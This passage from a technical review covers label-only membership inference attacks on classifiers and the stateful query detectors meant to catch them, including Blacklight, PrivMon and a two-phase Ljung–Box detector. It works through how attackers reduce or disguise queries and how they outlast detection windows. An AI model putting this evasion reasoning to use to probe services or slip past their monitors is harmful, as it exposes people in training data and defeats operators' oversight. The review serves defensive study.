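|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 700 | 61.3% |
| Boundary, using HopSkipJump | 6,000 | 64.5% |
| Augmentation | 10 | 69.2% |
| Boundary, using QEBA | 6,000 | 71.4% |
| OSLO | 1 | 96.2% |

On CIFAR-100, OSLO found 6.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the best of the other label-only attacks found 0.3%. Unlike YOQO, OSLO therefore gives an attacker a realistic chance of identifying some members with confidence. Sending several altered copies instead of one did not improve the results much, because the outcome nearly always depended on the most heavily altered copy.

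At its most precise setting on CIFAR-10, OSLO flagged 5% of members and 0.2% of non-members. If 1,000 of 10,000 candidates were members, it would flag 50 members and 18 non-members at those rates, for a precision of about 74% instead of 96%. This estimate is rough because the test included only 1,000 non-members, two of which were flagged.

OSLO needs 6 to 18 models, depending on the dataset, and each took up to 1.9 hours to train. Training the 12 models for CIFAR-10 one after another would take at most about 23 hours. The attacker can reuse the models for any number of records, so the training time per record falls as more records are tested. The attacker also needs data from the same population as the target's training data. In the CIFAR tests, the attacker had 25,000 images, as many as the target was trained on.

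An OSLO query should look to an operator like an attempt at transfer-based evasion, since both arrive as a single altered image with no series of similar queries before it. The size of the change may differ. OSLO allows each pixel to change by up to 80 steps on the 255-step scale, ten times the largest change in Song and colleagues' tests of evasion defences. An evasion attacker who has to fool a clinician as well as the model could not alter a scan that much. *OSLO* reports no test of whether an operator could use this difference to tell the two attacks apart.

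YOQO's altered copies might also stand out if an attacker tests many people. They are designed to lie near the decision boundary, so their top-1 scores may often be low. Getting 1,000 low scores from the same user could be a warning sign, even though a single one is unremarkable. This too is an inference, because Wu and colleagues plotted the scores of boundary-attack queries but not of YOQO's queries.

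### Newer ways to save queries

Attacks from 2025 and 2026 reduce the number of queries about each person in other ways. Some do this by having the attacker first send the target many queries about other records.

| Attack | Initial queries | Queries for each record tested | What the target receives about Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHAttack (2025) | 20,000, optional | 5 to 50 | Her scan and increasingly altered copies |
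| LoMime (2026) | Up to about a million | None | Nothing |
| XposedMIA (2026) | About 30 to 100 | 1 | Her unaltered record |

In DHAttack, by Li and colleagues, the attacker moves Alice's scan in equal steps towards a fixed image, such as a completely white one, and notes where the label changes. They don't search for the nearest point on the boundary. They then compare the distance to that point with the distances on 256 shadow models trained without her scan. An unusually large distance on the target model suggests membership. This comparison accounts for non-members that naturally lie far from the boundary.

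On the three CIFAR-10 models, DHAttack found 1.6% to 2.9% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with 30 to 50 queries per record. The rival attacks tested, which did not include OSLO, found at most 0.34%. The CIFAR-10 models had accuracy gaps of 24 to 33 percentage points. On two traffic-sign models with gaps of 7 and 8 points, DHAttack found only 0.16% and 0.68% of members. It was also weaker on tabular data, finding 0.34% of members in shopping records.

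Li and colleagues describe DHAttack as stealthier because it sends fewer queries, but they did not test it against a detector. Its queries are still altered copies of one image, so a monitor that looks for similar images might detect them. Unlike HopSkipJump's queries, they follow a fixed path, and only a few need to lie close to the boundary, so a monitor that looks for low confidence would have less evidence.

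In *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), the attacker first copies the target, a technique known as model extraction. They query the target with synthetic records and train their own model on the labels it returns. They then run the boundary search on the copy, where the target's operator cannot see the queries. On shopping, location and hospital records, the attack's accuracy on the copy was within 1% of its accuracy on the target. Copying the target took about as many queries as testing 1% of its training records directly.

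Extracting a copy first saves queries only if the attacker wants to test many people. If extraction takes a million queries, the attacker could use the same number to run 400 direct boundary searches of 2,500 queries each. The operator would also see an unusual stream of queries during extraction. The attacker makes synthetic records by varying a small starting set and favours those that the copy classifies with the least confidence. Many of the queries are therefore likely to resemble one another and lie near the boundary, and later ones depend on earlier answers. But they need not resemble the record of anyone the attacker later tests.

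*XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) exploits services that explain their answers. A counterfactual explanation shows a change to the record that would have altered the prediction. For example, it might show that the model would have predicted that Alice would not return to hospital if her blood pressure had been ten points lower. The attacker can use the size of that change to estimate her record's distance from the boundary. The attack can also use LIME, a tool that approximates the model around a record with a simple linear formula, from which the attacker can calculate a distance.

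The attacker first needs a small set of records that they know to be members or non-members to set the threshold. This limits the attack, because most attackers would not have known members. Once the threshold is set, the attacker needs only one ordinary query per person and no shadow models. Hamdache and colleagues report success rates of up to 0.95. An operator cannot always remove the leak by withholding explanations, because US and EU rules require them for certain decisions, including refusals of credit in the US.

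XposedMIA uses the same kind of information as the boundary attack, but the attacker doesn't send altered copies of Alice's record to get it. The attacker sends only the query a doctor would send, and the service's own explanation tool computes how the answer would change if the record were different. Any altered copies are made inside the service.

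## How are evasion attacks detected from their queries?

Researchers have had little success in telling a single altered image from an ordinary one. But a boundary search sends thousands of near-copies, which an operator can look for by keeping a record of past queries. A monitor that does this is called a stateful detector. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built an early one against evasion in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They assumed that every user needs an account and that opening one requires something of value, such as a valid phone number or credit card.

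### Distance to past queries

The detector handles each new query in four steps:

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns the image into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 most similar lists among the same account's earlier queries.
3. It averages the distances from the new list to those 50.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query and clears the account's history. The operator can then close the account.

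The researchers trained the encoder to produce similar lists for altered copies of an image and dissimilar lists for different images. Comparing pixels directly would be simpler but less reliable, because a slight shift or rotation changes many of them. The lists also take up less space than the images, and the operator doesn't have to keep users' pictures.

To set the threshold, the researchers imagined an innocent user sending all the CIFAR-10 training images in random order, and chose the distance at which the detector would flag 0.1% of the images. Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which makes an attack harder to hide. But the detector can't detect an attack until it has received as many queries as there are neighbours in the average, and the benefit levelled off at about 50 neighbours.

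Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested a detector against two label-only evasion attacks. Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average to produce one altered image and triggered 288 detections. NES, which estimates the best direction from random nearby points, needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections. Each was detected roughly once every 51 queries, about as often as the design allows, because the detector needs 50 past queries after each reset. Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the detector forces the attacker to obtain hundreds or thousands of accounts.

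Query-based detection cannot detect transfer-based evasion, where the attacker prepares the image on another model. To defend against this, Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest also training the model on evasion examples made with several other models. This reduced the success rate of one transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the model's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### Matching pieces of an image

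Closing accounts does little to stop an attacker who has many. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore keep one history for all accounts and reject each suspicious query, whoever sent it. This requires a faster method than pixel-by-pixel comparison, which took 23 minutes on their server to compare one large image with a million earlier ones.

Blacklight detects evasion attacks by comparing hashes of the queries. A hash function turns an input into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same number, but a slightly different input gives an unrelated one. Blacklight first rounds the pixel values so that very small changes disappear, then lays them out in a single line. It hashes every run of 20 neighbouring values together with a secret random value, so that outsiders can't predict the result. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 overlapping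 runs. Blacklight keeps the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint and flags a query if more than 25 of its hashes match the fingerprint of any earlier query.

This small example uses eight pixels, runs of four pixels and fingerprints of three hashes. The hash values are invented. Rounding puts pixel values from 0 to 49 in group 0, 50 to 99 in group 1, and so on.

| Query | Pixel values | After rounding | Hashes of the five runs | Fingerprint |
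|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's scan | 12, 61, 130, 133, 210, 75, 40, 198 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 1, 0, 3 | 17, 83, 45, 92, 61 | 92, 83, 61 |
| Altered copy | 14, 58, 127, 136, 213, 77, 38, 201 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 1, 0, 4 | 17, 83, 45, 92, 8 | 92, 83, 45 |
| Bob's scan | 140, 20, 95, 230, 160, 10, 115, 70 | 2, 0, 1, 4, 3, 0, 2, 1 | 34, 71, 5, 58, 26 | 71, 58, 34 |

All eight pixels differ between Alice's scan and the altered copy, but only the last one moves to another group, which changes one run and its hash. Two of the three hashes in the fingerprint still match, which is more than half, so Blacklight would flag the copy. Bob's scan matches neither Alice's scan nor the copy.

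Li, Shan and colleagues compared Blacklight with the earlier detector on CIFAR-10:

| Evasion attack | Attack queries flagged, earlier detector | Attack queries flagged, Blacklight | Queries before first detection, earlier detector | Queries before first detection, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 52 | 6 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 54 | 28 |
| NES, using labels | 1.3% | 98.4% | 52 | 2 |

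When the operator rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded against Blacklight within 100,000 queries, while 78% to 100% succeeded against the earlier detector. The comparison favours Blacklight because the earlier detector clears its history after each detection, so it can flag only about one query in 51. Its designers expected the operator to close the account after a detection. But the share of queries flagged is the more useful measure against an attacker with many accounts.

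### Missed attacks and false alarms

An operator can make Blacklight stricter by requiring fewer matches to flag a query. On CIFAR-10, Li, Shan and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.0% with a threshold of 25 matches and 0.74% with a threshold of 15. At the higher rate, a service that receives a million innocent queries a day would wrongly reject 7,400 of them. When they let attackers change images four times as much as usual, the stricter setting raised the share of Boundary Attack attempts detected from 40% to 95%, but left HopSkipJump at 40%.

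Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove that the false positive rate limits how many attack queries such a detector can catch. In their simplest model, the detector rounds each query to the nearest whole number and flags it if an earlier query gave the same result. Each ordinary image has its own number, and a false alarm occurs when an image strays to another. For an image with a single feature,

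highest possible detection rate = 1 − q × (1 − false positive rate)

where q is the probability that the attacker's random change moves a query from the centre of its rounding interval into another interval. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, q is 0.32. The detector can then catch at most 68% of attack queries with no false alarms, or 71% with a false positive rate of 10%. If the standard deviation is 1, the limit with no false alarms falls to 38%.

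The paper's experiments with Blacklight and PIHA, another detector that uses image hashes, showed the same pattern on real images. Raising the detection rate always raised the false positive rate, and larger changes by the attacker made the trade-off worse. A more general version of the proof shows that the limit also depends on how much ordinary queries differ from one another.

Ordinary queries differ least when they come from a video. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how often the two detectors flagged innocent images of different kinds:

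| Innocent queries | Blacklight | PIHA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet images | 0.16% | 0.14% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% |
| Infrared images from aircraft | 16.92% | Needs colour images |
| Successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% |

A false positive rate measured on a standard image collection may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on a real service. For example, a hospital that sends neighbouring slices of the same scan could trigger many false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes such errors to comparing a new query with earlier ones individually, since two innocent queries can be very similar by chance.

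### Signals other than similarity

Attackers who adapt their queries to the defence have also defeated detectors that rely on similarity alone, as Park and colleagues report.

Another signal is a small gap between the model's two highest class probabilities. Near the decision boundary, these might be 0.49 and 0.48, compared with 0.97 and 0.02 for a typical image. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) explains that an attacker who sees only labels has to send queries near the boundary, because farther away every small change gets the same label and the answers don't help the attacker choose a direction.

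Aithal and Li's defence uses only the highest probability the model gives any class. When that probability falls below a threshold, the defence adds random noise to the model's scores instead of flagging the user. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a threshold of 0.3 reduced the success rate of every evasion attack they tested to 8% or less. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about one percentage point, and thresholds above 0.6 lowered it by nearly five. The right threshold depends on the number of classes. In a model with two, such as "will return to hospital" and "will not", the highest probability is never below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.3 would have no effect.

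Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe an earlier detector that flags an account if the top two probabilities are nearly equal for many of its queries. They object that this signal may come too late, because an attacker whose queries are already near the boundary may be close to success. The detector also misses attackers who use several accounts.

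Park and colleagues look instead at how queries change from one to the next. They subtract each image from the one after it, then measure the angle between two successive changes:

delta similarity = cosine of the angle between (x₂ − x₁) and (x₃ − x₂)

The cosine is 1 if both changes point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose an attacker sends three copies of Alice's scan with random noise u₁, u₂ and u₃ added. The scan cancels out, so the changes between consecutive queries are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random noise patterns with thousands of values are almost perpendicular and about equally long. If each has length 1, each change has length about √2. The dot product of the changes is about −1, because u₂ is added in one and subtracted in the other, so the cosine is about −1/(√2 × √2), or −0.5.

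HopSkipJump's queries produced values mostly at −0.5, 1 and −1. A search along a straight line would give 1 and −1. Ordinary images produced widely scattered values. The detector, GWAD, collects the latest 256 values in a histogram and uses a small neural network to classify the histogram as an attack or not.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 queries from each attack, GWAD detected all the HopSkipJump queries and 99.98% of the Boundary Attack queries, while Blacklight detected 97.86% and 23.96%, respectively. GWAD also detected every query from QEBA, an attack it was not trained on. Its false positive rate on the infrared images from aircraft was 1.29%, compared with 16.92% for Blacklight, but it rose to 17.99% on successive film frames.

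### Similarity first, then timing

The detector that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 uses a second phase to handle queries that are similar but innocent. The first phase works like Blacklight but rounds more coarsely and uses more randomness. It sorts similar queries into groups, and is designed to miss fewer attacks even though this causes more false alarms. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the second phase examines the model's scores for them.

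An evasion attacker chooses each query in light of earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift as the search proceeds. Lee and colleagues expect the scores for stills from a security camera to vary without such a pattern. The detector takes the class that the model predicted for the first query in a group and follows the probability of that class through the rest. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test of whether values in a series are correlated with earlier ones. If the test considers only neighbouring values, it calculates

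Q = n(n + 2) × r² / (n − 1)

where n is the number of queries and r is the correlation between each score and the next. For 15 queries with a correlation of 0.6, Q is 6.6. Uncorrelated scores would produce a value at least that high only about 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, Q is 0.7, which uncorrelated scores would reach or exceed about 39% of the time.

The detector flags a group if this probability, the p-value, is below 2.5%. In tuning tests with groups of 15, that threshold caught every attack and flagged 2% of benign groups. A threshold of 1% produced no false alarms but caught only 52% of attacks.

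In their main test, Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries from each of 20 evasion attempts with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 video stills. They did this for five attacks, including Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. On ImageNet, the new detector had an average true positive rate of 1.00 and an average false positive rate of 0.06. Blacklight's rates were 0.91 and 0.42 with its default settings. Tuning Blacklight for accuracy lowered its false positive rate to 0.00, but it then caught only 54% of attack queries. On CIFAR-10, the new detector's rates were 1.00 and 0.00.

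The 0.06 is an average over the five attacks, and the highest rate was 0.09. These rates are hard to compare with those of other detectors because Lee and colleagues, in describing this test, define the false positive rate as the share of flagged queries that were innocent. That is a false discovery rate, and it would be higher on a service where attacks are rarer. Elsewhere they use the usual definition.

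They had also shuffled the stills, which removes drift between frames and makes the second phase's task easier. A second test kept the stills in order and used 100 sequences of each kind, with 50 queries in each. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged on ImageNet.

| Sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
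| Unrelated images | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one image | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

This is better evidence that the second phase can recognise innocent video, though the stills may not represent every kind of video. If a hospital sent the slices of a scan in order, the model's score might rise steadily as a tumour came into view and then fall. The scores would then be correlated even though nobody was attacking the model.

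The second phase did not flag the noisy copies because the researchers had added the noise at random, without using the model's earlier answers. A membership inference attacker who tests a record with random noise doesn't use earlier answers to make the copies either, so the second phase might miss that attack too.

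## Do query detectors catch membership inference on classifiers?

Detectors built against evasion also catch the boundary attack on membership, because it sends a long series of near-copies, as evasion attacks do. They do much worse against attacks that shift or rotate an image a few times. In *PrivMon*, Ko, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested this by running label-only membership inference attacks against Blacklight, which compares hashes of pixel values, and against PrivMon, their own monitor for privacy attacks. PrivMon reads only the incoming queries, so running it requires neither the model's weights nor its training data.

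### How PrivMon compares images

PrivMon keeps one history for all users and handles each new image in five steps:

1. AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, turns the image into a long list of numbers called neural features.
2. PrivMon compresses the features into a code of 2,048 bits.
3. It finds the two most similar codes among the last 5,000 queries.
4. It averages the distances to those two codes and flags the query if the average is 350 or less.
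5. It stores the new code and deletes the oldest one.

The operator can then refuse to answer a flagged query, return a random label or raise an alert.

Earlier research found that the distance between two images' neural features matches people's judgements of how similar the images look. AlexNet's features matched those judgements best, and the network is small enough to run quickly.

Unlike Blacklight, PrivMon uses locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar inputs similar codes. Each bit records on which side of a random plane through the feature space the image lies, and similar images lie on the same side of most planes. If θ is the angle between two images' features, measured from the origin of that space, then

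expected number of differing bits = 2,048 × θ / 180°

The codes for features 10 degrees apart would differ in about 114 bits, and the codes for features at right angles in about 1,024. If PrivMon's distance is the number of differing bits, the usual measure for such codes, its threshold of 350 corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees.

Suppose the history already contains Alice's scan and one shifted copy when another shifted copy arrives. If its distances to them are 180 and 240, the average is 210 and PrivMon flags it. If Bob's scan is 620 and 700 away from its two nearest neighbours, the average is 660 and the model answers as usual.

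The early stateful detector against evasion averaged over 50 neighbours, which would be too many here. The attacks in this test sent only five shifted or 11 rotated images per record, so most of the 50 neighbours would be unrelated. When Ko and colleagues tried 50 neighbours in a slower version of their monitor, it stopped these attacks only by also flagging 44% to 49% of innocent queries.

### Boundary searches, shifts and rotations

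The boundary attacks sent about 4,000 to 5,000 queries per record. The table shows each monitor's AUC for separating attack queries from innocent ones.

| Attack | Images | Blacklight | PrivMon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, using HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Boundary, using QEBA | CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Shifted copies | CIFAR-10 | 0.502 | 0.882 |
| Shifted copies | CIFAR-100 | 0.501 | 0.879 |
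| Rotated copies | CIFAR-10 | 0.548 | 0.948 |
| Rotated copies | CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.951 |

Both monitors also scored at least 0.993 against boundary attacks on CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. An operator who already runs Blacklight against evasion can therefore detect boundary-based membership inference well without adding another detector. However, Blacklight did no better than guessing against shifted copies.

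Ko and colleagues explain that shifted and rotated copies look alike to a person but differ greatly when compared pixel by pixel. Rotation recalculates most of the pixel values, so few runs of neighbouring values survive for a hash to match. A shift keeps most of the values but moves them. Take the eight rounded values from the earlier Blacklight example, 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 1, 0, 3, and split them into two separate runs of four. Moving everything one place to the right, with a 0 filling the gap, gives these runs:

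| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 4, 1, 0, 3 |
| Shifted | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 2, 4, 1, 0 |

Neither run matches, so all the hashes change. But if the detector hashed a run from every starting point, four of the five original runs would still appear in the shifted row. Lee and colleagues note that Blacklight can use separate runs to save time, so its failure on shifts may depend partly on its settings. Its failure on rotations is harder to avoid.

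Neural features change less because they reflect shapes and textures more than exact positions. To measure how much they help, Ko and colleagues applied locality-sensitive hashing directly to the pixels. On CIFAR-10, this version scored 0.772 for shifts and 0.874 for rotations, better than Blacklight but below PrivMon. When set to block attacks, the pixel version also flagged about 14% to 17% of innocent queries in these tests. PrivMon's shortcuts reduced its accuracy only slightly. A version that kept every past query and compared the features exactly scored 0.884 for shifts and 0.959 for rotations.

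### What can a blocked attacker still learn?

Ko and colleagues then had each monitor reject the queries it flagged and measured how well the attacks separated members from non-members. The last column shows PrivMon's false positive rate.

| Attack | Images | Attack success, no monitor | With Blacklight | With PrivMon | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, using HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 0.852 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0% |
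| Boundary, using HopSkipJump | CIFAR-100 | 0.955 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| Shifted copies | CIFAR-10 | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.535 | 1.9% |
| Shifted copies | CIFAR-100 | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.739 | 4.5% |
| Rotated copies | CIFAR-10 | 0.808 | 0.736 | 0.500 | 1.6% |
| Rotated copies | CIFAR-100 | 0.938 | 0.885 | 0.573 | 3.8% |

PrivMon reduced most of the attacks to guessing or close to it. It did worst on shifted CIFAR-100 images, where the attack still scored 0.739.

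These figures probably overstate the protection. Ko and colleagues assumed that an attacker stops after a rejection, and they scored the interrupted attack. But PrivMon has to accept one or two queries before it has anything to compare, and a boundary attacker usually sends the record itself first. The gap attack needs only the label returned for that record. On Choquette-Choo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model, the boundary attack was only 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the gap attack, so an attacker whose later queries were blocked could fall back on the gap attack and lose little accuracy.

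The success rates are also averages, which don't show how many members an attacker could still identify at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The threshold of 350 came from trying values between 250 and 450 on these same kinds of attack and data, so it may work less well on a new service.

### How many innocent queries does PrivMon reject?

A false positive rate of 4.5% means 45,000 false alarms for every million innocent queries. If the operator returns random labels for flagged queries, those 45,000 queries get labels unrelated to their images. A hospital could hardly accept that for its doctors' queries. It would have to use alerts instead, and its staff would receive far more than they could investigate.

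The false-alarm rate also varied with the attack under test. With the same threshold and window, PrivMon flagged 0.0% of innocent CIFAR-100 queries during the HopSkipJump test and 4.5% during the shift test. The 0.0% was published as 0.000, a fraction rounded to three decimal places, so the actual rate could be up to about 500 false alarms per million innocent queries.

The innocent queries were benchmark images, which are usually more varied than the images sent to a real service. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that PrivMon rejects innocent users who send similar images within the same window, but they expect this to be rare. In Park and colleagues' tests, however, two evasion detectors flagged about a quarter of successive film frames, which suggests that such rejections would not be rare for some services.

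An operator can't simply exempt such images, because an attacker can use video frames in place of shifted copies. In Ko and colleagues' tests on two video collections, these attacks scored between 0.866 and 0.912. PrivMon's AUC for detecting the frames was 0.830 on one collection and 0.930 on the other, compared with 0.750 and 0.698 for Blacklight. Lee and colleagues' detector is designed to let innocent video through, so it might also miss a membership inference attacker who sends video frames.

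### How long does the monitor remember?

At a million queries a day, a window of 5,000 covers only 7.2 minutes. Ko and colleagues calculate how many attack queries must nevertheless fall into the same window. Suppose the service receives Q queries a day and the attacker spreads M queries evenly over T days. One query in every QT/M then belongs to the attack, so some window of w queries contains at least

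w / (QT / M)

attack queries, rounded up. In their example, the attacker sends 50,000 queries in 30 days. One query in 600 is then part of the attack, and 5,000/600 is 8.3, so at least one window contains nine or more. To stay at one per window, the attacker would need 50,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 250 days.

This calculation counts all the attacker's queries, but PrivMon reacts only to similar ones. Queries about Alice don't resemble queries about Bob, so an attacker can test both over the same period. The relevant count is the number of similar queries about each person, which is often far below 50,000. The table shows the shortest time in which an attack could finish without two of its queries about one record falling into the same window, again assuming a million queries a day.

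| Attack | Queries per record | Window of 5,000 | Window of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted copies | 5 | 29 minutes | 10 hours |
| Rotated copies | 11 | 72 minutes | 1 day |
| Boundary, using HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 | 4,233 | 21 days | 14 months |
| Ko and colleagues' example | 50,000 | 250 days | 14 years |

The window is therefore a serious obstacle to a boundary search but a minor one to an attack that needs only a few shifted copies. The times also depend on traffic. They would be ten times as long at 100,000 queries a day and a tenth as long at ten million, so a busier service needs a larger window for the same protection.

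Ko and colleagues tested the effect by having an attacker check 2,500 records in parallel. Half of all queries came from the attacker, and each window of 5,000 held about one query per record. PrivMon missed between 90% and 98% of the attack queries. They then repeated the test with a window of 100,000:

| Attack | Images | Attack success, window of 5,000 | Attack success, window of 100,000 | False positive rate, window of 100,000 |
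|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted copies | CIFAR-10 | 0.778 | 0.521 | 5.0% |
| Shifted copies | CIFAR-100 | 0.907 | 0.650 | 8.9% |
| Rotated copies | CIFAR-10 | 0.811 | 0.500 | 5.7% |
| Rotated copies | CIFAR-100 | 0.905 | 0.578 | 9.8% |

The larger window restored most of the protection but produced more false alarms in three of the four cases. On CIFAR-100 shifts, PrivMon flagged 72% of attack queries and 8.9% of benign ones. At these rates, if 5,000 of a million queries came from an attack, it would flag about 3,600 of those and about 88,600 benign queries, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

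Ko and colleagues argue that an attacker would need about 1,196 days to get past the larger window. They divide 27,500 queries (11 for each of 2,500 records) by 23 a day, which assumes the attacker can send only one query per window across all records. But queries about different records don't resemble one another, so the attacker could include one for each record in every window and finish in about a day.

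Computing requirements are a smaller concern. PrivMon's memory use stayed at about 2.5 gigabytes as the window grew from 5,000 to 105,000 queries. Its speed depends more on image size. The test server could process more than two million CIFAR-10 images a day but only about 550,000 traffic signs, which have four times as many pixels. Medical scans are usually much larger than either.

### Attackers who know how PrivMon works

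Ko and colleagues also gave attackers a copy of PrivMon's feature network and full knowledge of its design and settings. When these attackers ran HopSkipJump but skipped every query that PrivMon would count as similar to an earlier one, they had too few answers to continue and scored 0.500.

Attackers who instead disguised the similarity between their queries were more successful. PrivMon flagged none of their queries, and they scored up to 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.86 and 0.97 without any monitor. Hiding the search therefore made the attack less accurate but didn't stop it. The test covered only 100 records, and the attackers needed their own classifier, trained on similar data.

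Disguising queries may weaken a membership inference attack more than an evasion attack. Lee and colleagues showed that an evasion attack could get past Blacklight and still produce a misclassified image with only a small change. In membership inference, any distortion that hides the queries can also make the measured distance less reliable. No experiment has compared how much disguising queries weakens each attack on the same model.

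### Attacks with few queries per record

Studies of newer label-only attacks have mostly tested them against defences other than query detectors. Wu and colleagues tested YOQO, their one-query attack, against five defences that change the training, the inputs or the outputs. Li and colleagues tested DHAttack against three such defences. Neither study tested a monitor that compares queries.

PrivMon's results suggest that DHAttack's low query count may not make it hard to notice. PrivMon separated 11 rotated copies from innocent queries with an AUC of 0.948. Neighbouring steps on DHAttack's path probably have similar neural features too, so PrivMon might easily detect its early steps if they arrive close together.

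DHAttack can also begin with 20,000 queries on other images, whose labels the attacker uses to train shadow models. Li and colleagues expect these queries to pass as normal use because the images are ordinary and unrelated. Blocking them would weaken the attack only slightly. On one CIFAR-10 model, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 1.56% of members with these queries and 1.38% without them.

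Lee and colleagues tested their detector only on evasion, but it should also catch a HopSkipJump membership attack, which sends the same queries as the evasion version. However, the detector examines the model's scores only after it has found at least 15 similar queries. The shift and rotation attacks in Ko and colleagues' tests end after 5 and 11 queries, too few to trigger this check. A DHAttack run of 30 queries could reach that minimum, and its steady path from one image to another might produce the drifting scores that the detector looks for.

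PrivMon works only on images because it uses AlexNet, which cannot process tabular data such as ages and blood pressures. Oksuz and colleagues mention query detection as one reason to avoid repeated queries about a record, but PrivMon would need a different way to measure similarity to monitor the kind of tabular service that LoMime attacks.

### What can a monitor see of a single query?

If an attacker sends one query about Alice, a monitor that compares queries with earlier ones has no related query to find. The nearest images in its history belong to other people and are about as far from Alice's image as from any new patient's. Loosening the similarity threshold wouldn't help, because the monitor would then flag ordinary patients' queries as often as the attacker's.

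This applies to the gap attack and score-based attacks as well as YOQO and OSLO. PrivMon is designed for a service that returns only labels. If the service also returns scores, LiRA can find two thirds as many CIFAR-10 members with the original image alone as with 18 variants, so a monitor that blocked every variant would still leave most of the leak in place.

An operator could instead count how many different people a user asks about. One account that tests 1,000 patients might stand out at a small clinic, but not at a large hospital. Attackers can also reduce this number. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential*, rank candidates before sending anything to the target. The attacker trains reference models with and without each record, then calculates

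loss gap = average loss without the record − average loss with it

Suppose Alice's record has an average loss of 2.1 in models trained without it and 0.1 in models trained with it, a gap of 2. Bob's record has losses of 0.03 and 0.01, a gap of 0.02. The attacker queries the target model on Alice's record and skips Bob's, because the model's output on Bob's record would reveal almost nothing about whether it was in the training data.

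The reasoning behind this ranking is that a large gap guarantees a useful test. If members and non-members are equally common and no loss exceeds B, the best test based on loss has

error rate ≤ 1/2 − loss gap / (2B)

With a maximum loss of 4, the limit is 25% for Alice and 49.75% for Bob. This assumes that the gap on the target model is the same as on the reference models, which an attacker can only estimate.

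At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ranking reduced the queries needed to find the same number of members by at least 83.1% on CIFAR-10, 60.6% on CIFAR-100 and 80.4% on CINIC-10. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who would otherwise send 1,000 queries would need at most 169. The remaining queries also concentrate on the most exposed people, so fewer queries don't mean proportionally less harm.

#### Comparing queries with the training data

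An operator who holds the training data can check a single query against it. *MIAShield* (Jarin and Eshete, 2023) uses this check to choose which models answer. The operator divides the training records into separate groups and trains one model on each group. When a query arrives, the system looks for a matching training record. If it finds one, it leaves out the model trained on that record and combines the answers of the others.

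With five models, for example, Alice's record might be in the third group. When someone queries her record, only the four models that didn't train on it answer, so an attacker gets the kind of answer that a non-member's record would get. Her doctor's query is handled the same way, so the system doesn't need to know who is attacking.

Jarin and Eshete tried several ways to find the match. An exact hash matches only identical images, while a perceptual hash also matches images that look nearly the same. They also trained a classifier to recognise records from each group, and combined the methods so that the system checks for an exact match first. Across seven attacks on three image datasets, MIAShield reduced the attacks' accuracy to about 50% and lowered the model's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

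MIAShield predates YOQO and *OSLO*, whose altered images would evade an exact match. A perceptual hash might still recognise a lightly altered copy, but *OSLO* allows large changes. If a match were missed, the model trained on Alice's record would contribute to the answer.

Using such a match as an alarm would be a mistake, because doctors regularly look up patients whose records are in the training data and would set it off during normal work. Refusing to answer would be worse, because an attacker could infer from the refusal that Alice's record was in the training data.

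## What can be monitored on language models and document stores?

PrivMon compares images, so the operator of a language model needs a different signal. The number of calls is the easiest to collect, because counting calls doesn't require reading any text.

### Counting calls

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* is a 2026 detection rule for Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets companies use language models on Amazon's servers. Every ten minutes, the rule searches the past hour of activity and raises an alert if one user or program has made at least 500 successful calls to the same model. It uses a log that Amazon keeps by default, which records who called which model but not the prompts.

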